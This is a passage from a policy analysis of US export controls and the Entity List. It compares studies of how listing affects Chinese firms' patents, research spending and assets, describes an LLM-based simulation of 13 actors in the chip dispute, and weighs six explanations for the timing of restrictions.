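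Subsidies had a coefficient of 0.541 on a logarithmic scale, so a firm with twice the subsidy had odds of listing

$$2^{0.541} \approx 1.45$$

times as high. Twice the income per worker multiplied the odds by about 1.27. Capital per worker and state ownership made no statistically significant difference.

The link with subsidies may partly reflect firm size, because large firms collect more money from the government and the model uses total subsidies without a separate measure of size. Albertson and colleagues compared 149 listed firms with 115,333 unlisted firms from the same industries and found that the average unlisted firm had only about 20 percent of the revenue that listed firms had before their listing.

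From 2006 to 2017, listed firms also filed notably more patents than other Chinese firms that regularly filed them, both at home and abroad, and more in high-technology fields. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found this in *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper, by matching the list to a global patent database and comparing the 182 listed firms they found with about 28,000 others. The listed firms' patents were of slightly lower quality, judged by how often later patents cited them, but the difference was too small to be reliable.

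These comparisons show that BIS tended to list firms that were already large, productive and inventive. They don't show that these firms were making rapid gains, because a firm that has led its field for 20 years can look the same as one that caught up last year when only levels are compared.

There are a few hints of growth. Cao and colleagues report that listed firms had a lower "patent age", which seems to mean that they had been filing patents for less time and, if so, had built up their larger collections faster. Huawei's spending on research and development also rose 70 percent in the three years before its listing, from 59.6 billion yuan in 2015 to 101.5 billion in 2018. But Huawei is a single, very unusual company, and it isn't in Hayakawa and Yang's sample because its shares don't trade on an exchange.

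Cao and colleagues measure the effects of listing by pairing listed firms with unlisted ones in the same sector that had similar patent histories. This method can't show whether BIS tends to list firms whose patenting is growing quickly. If a firm's yearly patents rose from 10 to 40 before BIS listed it, the method looks for an unlisted firm with a similar record. The paired firms' patent trends would therefore match before the listing even if BIS had chosen only fast growers, or only slow ones.

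Albertson and colleagues' study has a similar problem. They report that listed and comparison firms moved roughly in parallel before listing, but that may partly be because they weighted the comparison firms to resemble the listed ones. They also tracked finances, and a firm's revenue can stay flat in the year it makes a technical breakthrough.

A direct test would add the growth of each firm's patents or research spending to a model like Hayakawa and Yang's, along with the firm's size and military contracts. Hayakawa and Yang did not include that growth, and the other two teams did not try to explain why firms were listed.

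### Where the studies of effects disagree

Most research on the Entity List examines its effects on the listed firms. The findings conflict, especially on innovation. Two more papers add to the disagreement. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* (2025), in the journal *Sustainability*, tracks manufacturers traded on Chinese stock exchanges. Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025) study both listed firms and their suppliers in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a draft they call very preliminary.

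| Study | Sample | Change after listing |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 182 listed firms and about 28,000 others with patents, 2006–2021 | Patents down 9.9 percent, or 14.0 percent after adjusting for quality |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Exchange-traded firms, 15,653 yearly observations, 2015–2022 | Research spending unchanged; assets down about 6 percent; subsidies up about 23 percent |
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 listed and 115,333 unlisted firms, public and private, 2012–2024 | Revenue down 58 percent, jobs down 33 percent, assets down 36 percent |
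| *Trading Quality for Quantity?* | 2,891 exchange-traded manufacturers, 2015–2023 | More patents, of lower quality |
| Liu and colleagues | Listed firms and their Chinese and American suppliers | Research spending and patents up |

All five studies compare changes at listed firms with changes at unlisted firms over the same years and attribute the difference to the listing. They differ in which firms they compare and what they measure.

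One disagreement arises from how studies measure research spending. Several earlier studies found that listed firms raised their research spending as a share of assets. Hayakawa and Yang examine spending and assets separately. If assets fall by 6 percent and spending doesn't change, that share rises by about 6 percent. This explains the findings based on this measure but not those on patents.

The two patent studies cover different periods. The main analysis by Cao and colleagues covers firms that BIS listed between 2013 and 2019, and the entire fall in patents came from firms that had earlier worked with American inventors. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* covers listings from 2018 to 2023, when Beijing was pushing harder for self-reliance. The studies also measure quality differently, since Cao and colleagues count citations and *Trading Quality for Quantity?* uses the number of patents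 that went through China's fast-track process. Both found lower quality, so they disagree mainly about the number of patents. A firm under pressure to show results to its government could well file more patents of less value at home, but Cao and colleagues counted Chinese filings as well and still found a fall.

The gap between 6 percent and 36 percent for assets is easier to explain. Hayakawa and Yang's estimate covers the first year after listing, among companies large enough to trade on an exchange. Albertson and colleagues average over up to five years and include private firms. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese firms on the list had enough financial data for their analysis, which required at least three years of records after listing. Firms that collapsed quickly are therefore missing, which may be one reason Albertson and colleagues found no effect on solvency.

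Cao and colleagues found that the most innovative tenth of firms in each industry lost fewer patents than other firms, so a government that waits until a firm leads its field gets less from listing it. This is an argument for acting early. Hayakawa and Yang found that firms whose licences BIS reviewed case by case increased their stocks of goods by roughly 15 percent, probably because they expected a stricter rule. Firms under a presumption of denial did not, perhaps because it was too late. Buyers similarly stockpiled memory in 2024 ahead of an expected restriction.

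The studies also make claims about cause harder to support. If listing pushes Chinese suppliers to invent replacements, as Liu and colleagues find, then some of the gains that alarmed US officials from 2023 onwards resulted partly from earlier US restrictions.

### Thirteen simulated governments and companies

Past cases can't show what Washington would have done if China had been weaker, so simulations are attractive. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) had language models play 13 actors affected by the October 2022 controls, including the American and Chinese governments, Nvidia, Chinese chipmakers and AI laboratories, the European Union, Taiwan's TSMC, and the countries that make chip tools. The researchers based each role on the actor's documented record, including its aims and what it would not accept.

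In one version the actors argued for ten rounds, each choosing whom to persuade. They rarely changed position, doing so in 1 of 370 chances with the model DeepSeek-V3 and 13 of 390 with Qwen2.5-72B. The American political actors wanted broader controls. The companies on both sides, including Nvidia and its Chinese customers, wanted looser ones. Taiwan preferred to keep the controls as they were. China's government did too, because it could use them to justify self-reliance.

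In another version, the actors could propose joint projects and commit to them. They formed 77 coalitions, none with both American and Chinese members. When the researchers required every actor to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions had members from both countries. Those deals traded access for older and weaker chips but excluded the most advanced ones. Le and colleagues conclude that the actors could bargain with their rivals but preferred not to.

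The actors' positions resemble those in real politics, where Nvidia lobbied for looser limits and Beijing turned down chips it could have had. This is unsurprising, because the researchers built the actors from records of what their real counterparts wanted.

The simulation also can't show when a state restricts a rival, because it starts with the 2022 controls already in place. The researchers never varied how strong China was, the one change that would test whether a rival's gains trigger restrictions. They could do so easily, for example by running the same actors before any control exists, with China's chipmakers at 28 nanometres in some runs and 7 in others.

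The models might be remembering rather than reasoning. Le and colleagues checked whether several models already knew real outcomes from 2023 onwards, since a genuine forecast can't use that knowledge. A version of GPT-3.5 trained on data up to September 2021 still recovered four of six later facts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered all six. The chip simulation shows a likely sign of the same problem. The simulated American executive proposed extending the limits to Nvidia's A800 and H800, which Nvidia had not announced when the rule came out.

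The same project has a small forecasting record, for laws rather than export rules. Le and colleagues asked models to predict whether AI measures would pass. They averaged the models' accuracy on measures that passed and measures that failed, so random guessing scores 0.5. A model given text about the measure scored 0.80, and adding dated events from before the measure raised this to 0.89. Just knowing which jurisdiction had proposed the measure gave 0.86, so the events added little. When the models were given only a bill's title, to avoid hints about the outcome, they scored between 0.51 and 0.55 on American bills. These forecasts cover whether a measure will pass, not when a government will act, which is the question here.

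### How the six explanations fare

Fear of a coming shift in power, the explanation drawn from Fearon and Powell, fits the letters of August 2022, the refusal of ASML's EUV machines and the order on Anthropic's models. Each time, the government acted before its rival had the capability it feared. The explanation fits poorly from July 2025 onwards. A declining state should be most unwilling to make concessions that sharply shift the odds, yet Washington went from allowing sales of the H20 to allowing the far stronger H200 while Chinese models kept improving. Officials could answer that they expected the sales to slow Huawei, and that this would also prevent the shift. But the theory could then explain selling and refusing equally well.

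The idea that states use a chokepoint while it lasts explains what they restrict better than when they restrict it. Washington cut off foundries, EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory while Chinese buyers had no good replacement, and Beijing restricted minerals whose production it dominates. But American officials knew about chip renting by October 2023 and left that route open for three years, and they also spared the memory maker CXMT. Under this idea, a seller should loosen its controls once the rival has a substitute, but the United States approved the H200 when Chinese factories could not yet meet demand.

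Kot's argument about distinguishing civilian from military buyers explains why the October 2022 rule covered all of China, but it doesn't explain why BIS licensed large sales to Alibaba and Tencent in 2026. The Pentagon lists both as Chinese military companies, and Chinese buyers had not become easier to tell apart since 2022. Hayakawa and Yang's finding that state ownership did not raise a firm's odds of being listed is weaker evidence against Kot's argument, because private companies can also supply an army.

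Chen and Evers's claim about firms that resist fits the cases where controls were loosened or exemptions granted. Nvidia lobbied before both concessions of 2025, and the equipment industry probably saved CXMT from restrictions. Liu and colleagues also found that American suppliers' shares fell around the days when BIS listed their customers, while Chinese suppliers' shares rose. This finding, from an early draft, matches the division of interests that Chen and Evers describe. Their prediction about the start of restrictions failed. A government that gives way to its exporters should not have stopped sales of Nvidia's best chips in August 2022 or imposed the H20 control in April 2025. The claim also doesn't fit American AI developers, some of whom asked for restrictions.

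Late recognition is the only one of the six explanations in which the rival's gain is the main cause, and the drafting histories are strong evidence against it. In all four cases where a restriction followed a gain within six months, officials had identified the problem before the gain, though they may have been slow to act on it. A weaker version, in which a visible gain makes an old proposal urgent, is still plausible. The letters to SMIC's suppliers are the best example, followed by the H20 control. The cases of K2 and V3.2 suggest that this urgency has little effect when Washington wants something from Beijing.

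Bargaining and scandal explain more of the exact dates than anything else. Lutnick tied the return of the H20 to Chinese magnets, and concern about Beijing's reaction held back the listing of DeepSeek. Amazon's finding came a day before the order on Anthropic's models, and the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive broke days before the remote access rule. If restrictions were mainly bargaining tools, they should come just before talks. American restrictions did not fit this prediction. In 2023 officials kept their new rule well away from a summit, and in November 2026 the coming summit seems to have been an obstacle. China fit it better, announcing its widest rare-earth controls three weeks before agreeing to the truce that suspended them.

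Scandals are also easy to find after the fact. To know how often they lead to restrictions, one would also have to count those that didn't. For example, SK Telecom lost its access to Anthropic's model because of suspicions about the company, but those suspicions did not by themselves lead to an export control.
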